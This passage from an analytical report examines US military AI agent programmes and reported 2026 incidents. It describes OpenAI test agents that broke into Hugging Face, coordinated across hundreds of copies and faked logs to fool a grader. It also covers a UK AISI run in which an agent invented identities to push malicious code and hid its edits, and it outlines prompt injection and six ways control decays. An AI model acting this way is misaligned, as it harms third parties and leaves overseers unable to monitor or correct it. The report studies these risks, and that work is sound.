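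The third and most common kind of command agent does routine office work. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil, the Department's AI portal. It lets staff create an agent by describing a job in ordinary language, without programming. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* gives summarising action items and drafting award submissions as examples. These agents run on Gemini, Google's general model.

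TechRadar's *Le Pentagone déploie plus de 20 000 agents IA par semaine* reports, citing Breaking Defense, that Pentagon staff made more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page Google paid for on Defense One's site, later put the total above half a million. These totals are weak evidence of capability. TechRadar also reports about 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent, so many agents were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped. The popular ones draft after-action reports, prepare estimates, analyse images and review financial documents.

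These agents work on unclassified networks, and a person starts each session. Emil Michael said in March that the Department would "get to classified and top secret" later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). By September, more than two million people had used GenAI.mil in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). An intelligence security official told Defense One that it would be nearly impossible to govern all the agents that the Department's offices were starting to use. An agent that drafts award citations needs little governing, but the official's worry matters more if the same tool reaches networks that carry targeting data.

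### Agents for cyber work

Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents. Its staff of about ten civilians and soldiers build an agent for each of the command's work roles, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst, and train it to the Army's standard for a human in that role. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in August that 17 teams were searching the Department's network every day, some or all of them made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*. By October the task force had planned a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents' work includes both defending the network and attacking others, MeriTalk (2026) reports.

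Eubank said the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models because of the cost of tokens and the lack of AI governance. But ten people created their first agents in about 45 days, so they most likely adapted an existing model, perhaps one published for anyone to use, rather than training a large one from scratch. Such a model may be general even if it is weaker than the best commercial ones.

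Eubank said that all of Lexington's work has a human in the loop and that the machine teams check in with their human teams daily. These sound like two different arrangements, because a person who approved each action would hear from the agents far more than once a day. Ceder reports in Military Times that Eubank claimed in the same speech that an agent can do in two days what took an analytic support officer six months. If so, each daily check would cover about three months of an analyst's output, and a person could review only a sample of it. Perhaps the agents ask before taking any risky step and the daily check-in is for retraining, but the public remarks don't settle this.

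The command plans to loosen its control over the agents. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, and Eubank has asked how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He said none of the agents had yet strayed. But they have had few chances to, because the task force first trains them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network, and lets them do little outside it.

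The agents the Army is buying under Project Griffin have a smaller job, which is to read its network sensors and respond to intruders. The project grew out of exercises in which the Army asked technology companies how they would answer thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes one, set in an imaginary crisis in the Pacific, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the companies. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the requirements for the agents. The system may respond in seven ways, from temporarily blocking traffic to repairing a vulnerable program. Administrators set how confident it must be before each level of response. They also get a record of every action, a switch that stops pending actions within seconds, and a way to undo what the agents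 have done.

Griffin's undo button is useful only if some actions happen before anyone approves them, so the system seems designed for a person on the loop, supervising it. The officials in charge describe this as a later goal. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, spoke of agents responding with a human operator and "perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Nobody has named a model, but Army officials pressed vendors to keep token costs down, which suggests they expect the agents to use language models.

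The Army expected to make two awards on 16 October, after choosing from 108 submissions. Pugh said the Army's existing monitoring software, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity about 90% of the time. False alarms matter just as much for an agent that acts on what it detects, because each one could cut off a legitimate user.

ECHOTRIBBLE is the only one of the six whose published requirements specify little supervision. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that Army Cyber Command wanted agents that would move through an adversary's networks and "neutralize" targets there. Officials described the missions as primarily offensive in a document answering vendors' questions. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a non-profit in Georgia, runs the programme with the Army. Its public page, quoted in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc,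 2026), specifies that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The organisers' slides also describe software that can copy itself from one device to others.

No working tool is publicly known. The centre received 65 white papers, heard five companies present and picked one bid on 8 October, without naming the company. According to its slides, it had planned a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after work began. The contract was still pending in October, so that date has probably slipped.

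According to Help Net Security, ECHOTRIBBLE's operators could set starting conditions for where and what to attack, and its agents would report back as little as possible, so people would apparently approve its attacks only once, before releasing it.

No public document identifies a model for ECHOTRIBBLE, and it might not use a large one. The requirements call for a lightweight tool that works on networks with no outside connection. Such a tool could not include a frontier model or reliably call one over the internet, so it would have to use a small model or more ordinary software.

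William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, compared such agents with the young Marines whom the military trusts with live ammunition. The Marines know enough about the world to sense when they shouldn't shoot, but he said current public AI does not, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. A small model would presumably know even less. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". He may well be right, but agents don't have to be general to be dangerous in this way. In 1988, for example, the Morris worm, a short program written by a graduate student, spread through the early internet much faster than he had intended and clogged thousands of computers.

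### A general model in a narrow job

Lexington's agents each have one job, and so do most of the agents that staff build on GenAI.mil. But an agent with a narrow job can run on a general model. A spam filter can only sort messages, whereas an agent that drafts award submissions on Gemini runs on a model that can also write software, translate Russian and explain how a radar works.

The software around the model, called a harness, keeps the award agent narrow by determining which tools and files the agent can use. According to AFCEA, the military communications association, Eubank said that Lexington's staff develop both the harnesses and the agents, and that there are "no rogue things going on" because every agent learns a work role.

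That reassurance depends on how the model was trained for its role. If Lexington trained a small model only on network logs, its exploitation analyst could not do much else. If it gave a general model further training for the role, the model would get better at the role and would probably keep most of its other abilities. An administrator could then turn the analyst into a planner by changing its instructions and connecting it to different tools, which might take an afternoon. Turning a spam filter into a planner would require a new model.

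A general model can also act outside its role without an administrator's help. Language models receive both their orders and their working material as text, and attackers have exploited this by hiding instructions in documents. An agent reading logs might follow a line that looks like a new order, using skills its job never called for. A narrow classifier would only give the line a score. This is one reason Army officials told vendors not to let the agents become a new way into the network.

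Researchers can measure an agent's breadth by testing the model alone, but they have to test the whole agent to measure its planning, because a harness with memory and repeated attempts lets the same model finish much longer tasks.

### The six programmes against the four tests

These scores are based on how each programme's officials or sellers describe it. Where the public record does not identify the model, the breadth score is a guess based on the agents' intended work. All the awareness entries are guesses based on the kind of model involved, since none of the programmes appears to have published a test of awareness.

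| Programme | Breadth | Planning | Awareness | Authority without approval | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | High | Medium | Some, if it uses frontier models | Low | Agents combine many kinds of intelligence into options, and commanders choose |
| Thunderforge | Medium | High, if it works as advertised | Some, from its language models | Low | Agents test and revise whole plans, but staff decide whether to use them |
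| GenAI.mil agents | High in the model, low in most agents | Low | Some, from Gemini | Low | One general model does many small office jobs that people start |
| Task Force Lexington | Medium | Medium | Unknown | Low, and due to rise | Agents fill several cyber roles, and a board may let them do tasks unsupervised |
| Project Griffin | Low | Low | Unknown | Medium | The system may act first, but only in seven ways that people can undo |
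| ECHOTRIBBLE | Unknown | High, as specified | Unknown, probably low | High, as specified | Only the requirements are public, and they ask for long independent missions |

None of the six scores high on every test. The programmes with the broadest abilities mostly give advice, and the one with the most authority on paper may have to run on a small model. This fits the view that militaries keep general AI under supervision, at least for 2026, but it would be easy to change. Agent Network would need only more authority. ECHOTRIBBLE would need a better model that still fits in a small space, and laboratories improve small models every year.

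Lexington deserves more attention than its scores suggest. It is the only one of the six programmes in which officials have described a routine for widening the agents' authority in steps as trust in them grows, and it covers both defence and attack. If the board keeps approving these expansions, the Army could end up with a broad agent that has substantial authority without ever deciding to build one.

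### Why cyber work rewards general ability

A missile's guidance program gets the same few kinds of input on every flight. Targeting is harder, because an enemy can paint its lorries or cover them with branches, but engineers can still collect thousands of examples, train a narrow program on them and test it on similar ones.

Computer networks differ far more from one another. An agent that enters an unfamiliar one may find old databases, security cameras, building controls and notes in another language, connected in ways that no diagram records. Nobody can train it in advance on that particular mixture, so it has to read what it finds, work out what each part is for and change its plan as it learns.

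Defenders need the same skills. According to Carnegie Mellon University, an officer named Nesburg helped move the US Air Force towards detection that starts from a hypothesis: an analyst supposes that an intruder wants a particular system, works out what traces this would leave, and looks for them. A narrow detector can recognise patterns already recorded, but to form a good hypothesis an analyst must know what the base does, how the enemy behaves and how the network is laid out. The method proved hard to scale up, and Nesburg now studies how agents could help.

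One cyber operation also contains many kinds of work, including reading code, writing programs, searching documents, keeping notes and explaining the results to a commander. Many of these tasks resemble ordinary programming, so progress in general models carries over to them. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an essay by a hobbyist with military training who runs dozens of agents at home, quotes results for Claude Mythos Preview, a general model. The model wrote attack code that would have taken a well-paid expert a working day, but it failed a code-breaking challenge and failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. General models are uneven, so an officer who has watched one succeed at hard tasks can't assume that it will manage an easy one.

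The best example of a general model in a real attack comes from hackers without a military laboratory. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, dates the first documented autonomous cyberattack to September 2025. This is apparently the campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November. The company said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations. By its estimate, the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, and people made only a handful of decisions in each operation. Some of the findings Claude reported were false. Anthropic was describing its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate its usefulness to spies. The hackers repurposed a commercial programming tool, which they could not have done with a narrow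 model.

The risk of losing communications also favors more general agents. A drone that loses its signal near a target only has to keep the target in view, but an agent that loses contact inside a foreign network may have to make choices for days, with no operator to consult when it finds something unexpected. Secrecy makes this worse, because every message home could expose the agent. The War on the Rocks essay proposes that commanders decide how far to trust agents by watching how they perform when cut off from command, much as an army judges a junior officer. That test would make sense for a general agent but would be close to pointless for a guidance program, which always operates without consulting anyone.

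The opponent's speed is the weakest of the usual arguments for general cyber agents, because it favours quick, narrow programs, as it does in missile defence. A large model that thinks for a minute may be too late to block a suspicious connection. Griffin's short list of responses suits that kind of work. General ability is more useful in slower work, such as preparing an attack or finding an intruder who has been hiding for months.

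A command that wants both speed and generality may end up with quick, narrow responders and a general agent that investigates and sets what they look for. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that armed forces are adopting such agents faster than they are developing the means to control them. They call the result a "control deficit", which comes from weaknesses in robustness, trust and governance.

### What public records cannot show

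Most of the uncertainty in the table comes from a few missing facts, some of which would be easy to supply. Knowing a model's name and version would do much to settle how broad its abilities are, because independent researchers have already tested the well-known models. If the Army has altered a model, as Lexington probably has, outside testers could give it tasks unrelated to its job. If an exploitation analyst could also plan a supply convoy, for example, it would be a general model in a narrow role.

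To judge how well an agent plans, outsiders would need to know how long it has worked without help and how often it succeeded. Officials prefer comparisons such as six months of work done in two days, but these measure the amount of work. An agent may sort a million log entries in two days without ever taking a step that depends on the one before. Following one intruder for an hour might take fifty such steps.

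Tracking the agents' authority requires a list of the actions they may take without prior approval, and a record of how that list has changed. Army Cyber Command must already have something like it, since its governance board decides which tasks agents may do alone. The number of approvals would matter too, but an officer who accepts 99% of an agent's recommendations may be supervising an excellent agent or may have stopped reading them. Some airport security services check whether screeners are paying attention by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray display. The Department could similarly plant bad targeting options in Agent Network during exercises and count how many the commanders catch.

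Awareness would be the hardest to establish, because an agent may recognise a test. Researchers could give Lexington's agents the same orders in the sandbox and on the live network, then compare what they do. A difference would be a warning that the agents may be able to tell the two apart. If there were no difference, the agents might be unaware, or they might have had no reason to behave differently.

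The Department has a fair reason to keep some of this secret. An enemy that knew how confident Griffin had to be before blocking a connection could keep its activity just below that threshold. But an enemy would learn very little from the share of recommendations that officers reject, or from whether a person approves each action or looks at a summary once a day. Congress could ask GAO to collect these figures for all six programmes and publish only the totals.

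## Whether general agents stay within their orders

The agents in these six programmes would add little to takeover risk if they reliably did what officers told them and then stopped. A general agent connected to a command network would then be about as dangerous as the people in charge of it, which is a serious problem but not a new one. If agents sometimes go beyond their orders, each permission a governance board grants them also increases the harm they could do without anyone choosing it.

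Most of the older evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave a model an incentive to break its instructions and watched whether it did. In July 2026, agents in two separate tests went beyond their tasks and acted against real companies and people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to see the most its models could do, so it left out the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and let many run for days.

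Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI acknowledged in its August technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents given these tasks rarely gave up. They searched the systems around them for another way to pass, and some began leaving messages for each other on a server that OpenAI had set up only to supply software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

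METR describes the agents as believing and wanting things, which is shorthand for what the models wrote in their chain of thought, the notes they produce while they work. According to these notes, the attack resulted from a mistake. Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted it, because as far as METR could tell, OpenAI did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their logs and fail them. They spent the next days looking for ways to fool this grader, and broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding records that would show how it worked.

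The agents used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents' instructions had clearly limited them to the intended flaw. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. In their notes they acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but reasoned that it would help the other agents. At least one agent judged it malicious and refused.

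Some agents also tried to hide what they had done. METR found clear interest in tampering with logs in at least 20% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied, and faked entries in about 7%. All the faked entries it found were small tests. When the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated grader, and OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. This is only partly reassuring, because officers supervising an agent at a headquarters would depend on the same kind of log.

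Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the server crashed in early July, OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then, the agents had also broken further into OpenAI's own systems.

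OpenAI blames the attack on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that training had taught its models some of the behaviour. They had sometimes earned rewards by copying hidden answers or getting round the limits of their environment. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, an unreleased research prototype. That model powered about 95% of the agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

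METR's inquiry was independent but limited. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, investigating seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential details. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators about the conduct of its own copies.

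### The British runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, found similar behaviour in its own tests later that month. It was running seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the agents' remit in 10 of the 122 runs:

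| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long-running Mythos 5 agent, so the table is a poor guide to how often a typical run would go wrong. That agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent aimed its deception at people, so deception by agents is not limited to automated graders like those in the OpenAI case.

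AISI had made this easier by giving the agents open access to the internet and switching off the developers' filters. It also never told the agents not to manipulate people, because it had not thought that necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But some agents overreached even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's test environment, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert. AISI is still unsure whether the agents thought the people they contacted were part of a fictional exercise.

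An explicit rule might have prevented some of this, but OpenAI's agents had a rule and spent days looking for ways round it.

OpenAI claims in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. At the end of that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI does not appear to have published those tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the model attacked other systems or merely edited files it should have left alone. The decision suggests that OpenAI had not solved the problem two months after the Hugging Face incident, and that a laboratory will sometimes hold back a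 model because of it.

### Overreach and the pursuit of power

In both July cases, the agents pursued an assigned task by means nobody had permitted. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits METR's findings, and it also means that a harmless goal did not keep the agents from doing harm.

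Some of what OpenAI's agents did resembles instrumental convergence. They acquired internet access, administrator rights and other people's credentials because these were useful for passing a test. In Stix and colleagues' terms, the agents' affordances kept growing while their permissions never changed.

A bid for lasting power would also need the long-term objectives that Carlsmith describes, but these agents were trying to get a passing score on a task that would end within days. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some of the remaining agents waited for the service to recover, apparently because they thought the lockout was a fault. Few seem to have cared about their own survival. Several risked or gave up their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked, and a coordinating agent once told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

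That willingness is reassuring about self-preservation but less so about cooperation. Stories of AI takeover usually depend on many copies of a model working together even though each gives something up, and hundreds of copies did so here without anyone telling them to. They divided up the work, and some adopted digital signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another. They also argued, duplicated each other's work and never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

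Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI regards it as an outlier. Nobody can settle this disagreement from the published evidence, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI did lose control of the agents for several days, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, because it had not noticed what they were doing and so could not correct it. It regained control once its staff understood what was happening and shut the models down.

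### The October review of the evidence

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged loss of control "weakly plausible" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 recent studies that tested for eight properties that threat models treat as necessary, such as strategic deception, reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) and self-preservation.

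Three reviewers independently judged whether each study's experiment measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They scored each answer as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and the majority score stood. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Mostly doubtful scores made the finding weakly plausible, or weakly implausible if the study had found the property absent. Mostly reasonable scores would have made it highly plausible or highly implausible.

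Six of the eight properties, including deception and reward hacking, were rated weakly plausible. Evidence that models could copy themselves and survive independently was speculative because the only two studies had conflicting results. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, since models that answer questions about themselves correctly may just have memorised the answers. No study scored well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

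"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of how likely loss of control is. It doesn't mean "probably won't happen," and it isn't an official warning. Uuk and colleagues add that the evidence earned only a weak grade even though they probably over-sampled striking positive results, which attract more attention.

The review covers models available up to mid-2025, and the July cases supply some of the evidence it found missing. Its most common criticism was that researchers had built artificial situations that might not resemble real use. Nobody designed the Hugging Face attack as an experiment in misbehaviour, and the agents attacked a real company. The July cases therefore strengthen the evidence on reward hacking considerably and on deception less, and they add little on self-preservation or independent survival. Their evidence on awareness is ambiguous, because the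 agents reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them but could have learned from the task itself that they were in a test.

Uuk and colleagues also weaken their own headline finding by noting that researchers can't responsibly run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should test whether a model can survive on the internet against its owners' wishes by letting it try. Evidence about these properties might therefore never earn the top grade before a disaster, however real the danger was.

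### From test environments to armed forces

The behaviour looks less alarming for most customers because OpenAI's tests differed from its ordinary products. After the incident, the company measured how often a model compromised the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The checking system in OpenAI's products would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

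A military cyber unit might not get that benefit. Its agents have to attack software, so the unit would also have to remove the filters that OpenAI removed for the test. Claude Gov's monitoring software cannot intervene, and the Department of Defense has asked OpenAI for fewer refusals. Army Cyber Command also builds its own harnesses. Unless the unit adds its own controls, its agents could end up running in a set-up closer to ExploitGym's than to ChatGPT's.

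The work is similar too. An exploitation analyst's job is to get past obstacles that someone put there on purpose, and training that rewards this may also teach a model to treat its own side's restrictions as obstacles. War would also produce impossible tasks, as faulty benchmarks do. An enemy might repair a weakness just before the agent tries to use it, or intelligence officers might send the agent after a file that no longer exists. OpenAI found that agents given longer to reason were more likely to join the message board, and the Army's requirements for ECHOTRIBBLE include long missions with little supervision.

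A command that ran hundreds of copies of one model also could not count on them to check one another. In a human unit of five hundred, somebody would probably object to a plainly improper plan or report it. Nearly all of METR's 533 agents went along with one, perhaps because almost all were copies of the same model and had the same inclinations.

Other differences make the July findings less applicable to armed forces. The prototype behind most of the attack was unusually persistent, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Eubank's command has avoided commercial frontier models, and weaker agents might fail at an impossible task and stop. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped in both tests, is publicly available, and OpenAI has an agreement to supply classified networks.

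Closed networks are a better protection. OpenAI's agents could reach the internet through software connected to it. A properly run secret military network has no such connection, so an agent there could not have reached Hugging Face. It could still misuse services it shared with other agents, as OpenAI's agents did first, and a closed network would not contain an offensive agent, which works outside its owner's network from the start.

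Staged permissions like Task Force Lexington's would help if misconduct grew gradually and somebody noticed it. They could catch an agent that is careless from the start, but they are less likely to catch one that behaves well on a hundred solvable tasks before misbehaving on the first impossible one.

The strongest evidence on the Army's side is Eubank's statement that none of his agents has strayed. He is in a position to know more than outsiders, so the statement deserves some weight. But he did not say how many missions the agents had run or how many attempts had been made to detect misconduct, and OpenAI's staff saw signs of misconduct for weeks without realising what they meant. A clean record also proves little when the number of runs is small. If an agent strayed in 3% of runs, roughly the share for GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's table, a command would still have about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰)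 of seeing no misconduct in twenty runs.

### Six ways to lose control of a military agent

Agents can escape their commanders' control without trying to cheat. The line about waypoint-following drones that Defense One quoted comes from Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, who argues that military rules still treat control as something a person either has or lacks. He lists six ways in which it can decay:

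- **Interpretive divergence.** The agent takes an order to mean something other than what the officer meant. An enemy can encourage this by planting false information.
- **Correction absorption.** The agent acknowledges a correction and makes a new plan that leads to nearly the same behaviour.
- **Belief resistance.** The agent has gathered so much evidence for its own assessment that an officer's contrary judgment barely changes it.
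- **Commitment irreversibility.** Many small steps, each within the agent's authority, add up to something that nobody can undo.
- **State divergence.** The officer's picture of what the agent is doing goes out of date, so that new orders no longer fit the situation.
- **Cascade severance.** One compromised agent behaves oddly, others react by becoming harder to correct, and they in turn look compromised to the rest.

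State divergence occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents carried out an attack during what OpenAI was running as a test. Correction absorption is harder to judge from that case because, as far as published accounts show, nobody ordered the agents to stop while they were working. OpenAI shut them down from outside. The incident therefore shows agents ignoring their original limits, but it is little evidence of how they would respond to a recall.

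Sahoo proposes continuously measuring each kind of failure on a scale from 0 to 1 and taking the lowest of the six scores as the quality of control, reasoning that good communication can't make up for an agent that ignores corrections. If the score fell below 0.6, software outside the agent's reach would limit it to actions that people can reverse. Below 0.2, the agent would have to fall back on a safe behaviour chosen in advance.

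Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and the commander tells them to ignore it. One drone accepts the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. The score drops from 0.92 to 0.58, the restrictions apply, and the commander resets the drone's beliefs. The mission returns to normal after 45 minutes. Sahoo chose all these numbers himself, so the example shows how the parts are meant to fit together, not whether they would work. Some of his measures also depend on the agent reporting its own confidence and activity honestly, which makes them less reliable because agents have faked log entries.

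### Tests that could settle it

A laboratory's tests of its own product can't settle how a military version behaves. Testers would need to run the agent as a unit does, with the same harness, the same filters removed and the same monitoring. They could give it both solvable and impossible missions on a copy of a military network, and leave open a forbidden route that appears to work. Half the runs would include an explicit order not to use that route. An agent that reports "this can't be done" in the impossible cases would be much safer than one that succeeds more often by ignoring the order.

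The number of test runs matters as much as the test design. If an agent never strays from its orders in 300 independent runs, testers can be about 95% confident that it strays in fewer than 1% of such runs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without straying. A command that sends out thousands of agents would need at least the larger test, and should repeat it whenever it changes the model.

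Testers could also recall agents when they are close to success, since that is when an agent focused on its task loses most by obeying. Sahoo's measure for corrections would suit these tests. It divides the change in behaviour that a correction produced by the change the officer wanted, so an agent that stops completely scores 1, and the drone in his example, which only partly complies, scores 0.4.

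None of these tests would distinguish overreach from a search for lasting power. To do so, a simulated mission would have to offer the agent something useless for its task but valuable afterwards, such as a way to keep its access once the mission ends or to stop its operators from replacing it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether an agent would go further under other conditions and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. If agents regularly passed up chances to gain lasting power but still cheated on their tasks, takeover would look less likely, though ordinary overreach would remain a problem for commanders. If they took those chances, the case for keeping general agents off military networks would become very strong.

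Outsiders may never see such results. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the safety measures under discussion in August as secret. But a laboratory could publish an informative experiment without exposing any military system. It could stop rewarding models in training for getting round the limits of their environment, then test whether they still attack permitted targets well and leave everything else alone. OpenAI already has 198 tasks that bring out the unwanted behaviour.

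## Accident and escalation, and whether they can lead to loss of control

An agent can do great harm without exceeding its orders. Automated weapons have killed people on their own side while working much as their designers intended, and bad advice from a computer could help turn a crisis into a war. Some critics think these narrower dangers are the real problem with military AI.

### The Patriot shootdowns

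During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three people aboard, according to the think tank CNAS (2017). The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the F-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Department of Defense, found three main failures. The radio system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves worked very badly, as it already had in exercises. Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars and command posts, so a crew could be working almost alone. The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

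That procedure suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had expected. Such attacks would have required the batteries to react faster than people can, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains. Instead, the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even an accurate classifier would often be wrong when it raised an alarm. If it detected all nine missiles but mistook one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would raise about eight false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

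The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly aircraft at 18% of the Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that for 12 years it had trained the officers in charge to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had withered. The Patriot had a person on the loop, but that person had lost much of the ability to catch the system's mistakes.

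The laboratory's team blamed "undisciplined automation" of the Patriot's controls, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The team recommended giving operators effective control and reconsidering how much expertise a crew needs. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control. Both recommendations call for more than a button that a person must press, since a crew that sees only the software's label for a target will usually approve the engagement.

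The second shootdown came ten days after the first. An owner can end an accident by stopping the system, but in war that can cause more deaths than leaving a faulty system on. The Army kept using its Patriots because it needed them to stop missiles, and they had destroyed at least eight of the nine they engaged.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the night shift at a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Its computer indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, that the warning system was new and he didn't trust it, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.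 The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket engines.

The popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war goes too far, because he could not launch anything and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But the false alarm came at a dangerous time. Soviet leaders feared an American surprise attack, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

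Petrov rejected the alarm by using knowledge from outside the warning system. The computer could count flashes but could not take into account what an American president might plausibly do. This is an argument for more general AI in warning centres, since a language model could consider that a country starting a nuclear war would launch more than five missiles. That ability would be hard to test, though, because the model's training data probably includes accounts of Petrov, and it might repeat his answer without being able to handle a new kind of false alarm. Researchers have begun to use simulated wars to study how such models behave in unfamiliar crises.

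### Simulated wars between language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries, each controlled by a copy of the same language model. Over 14 simulated days, each copy could send messages and choose up to three actions a day from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences. The simulations began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, and the researchers ran them with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

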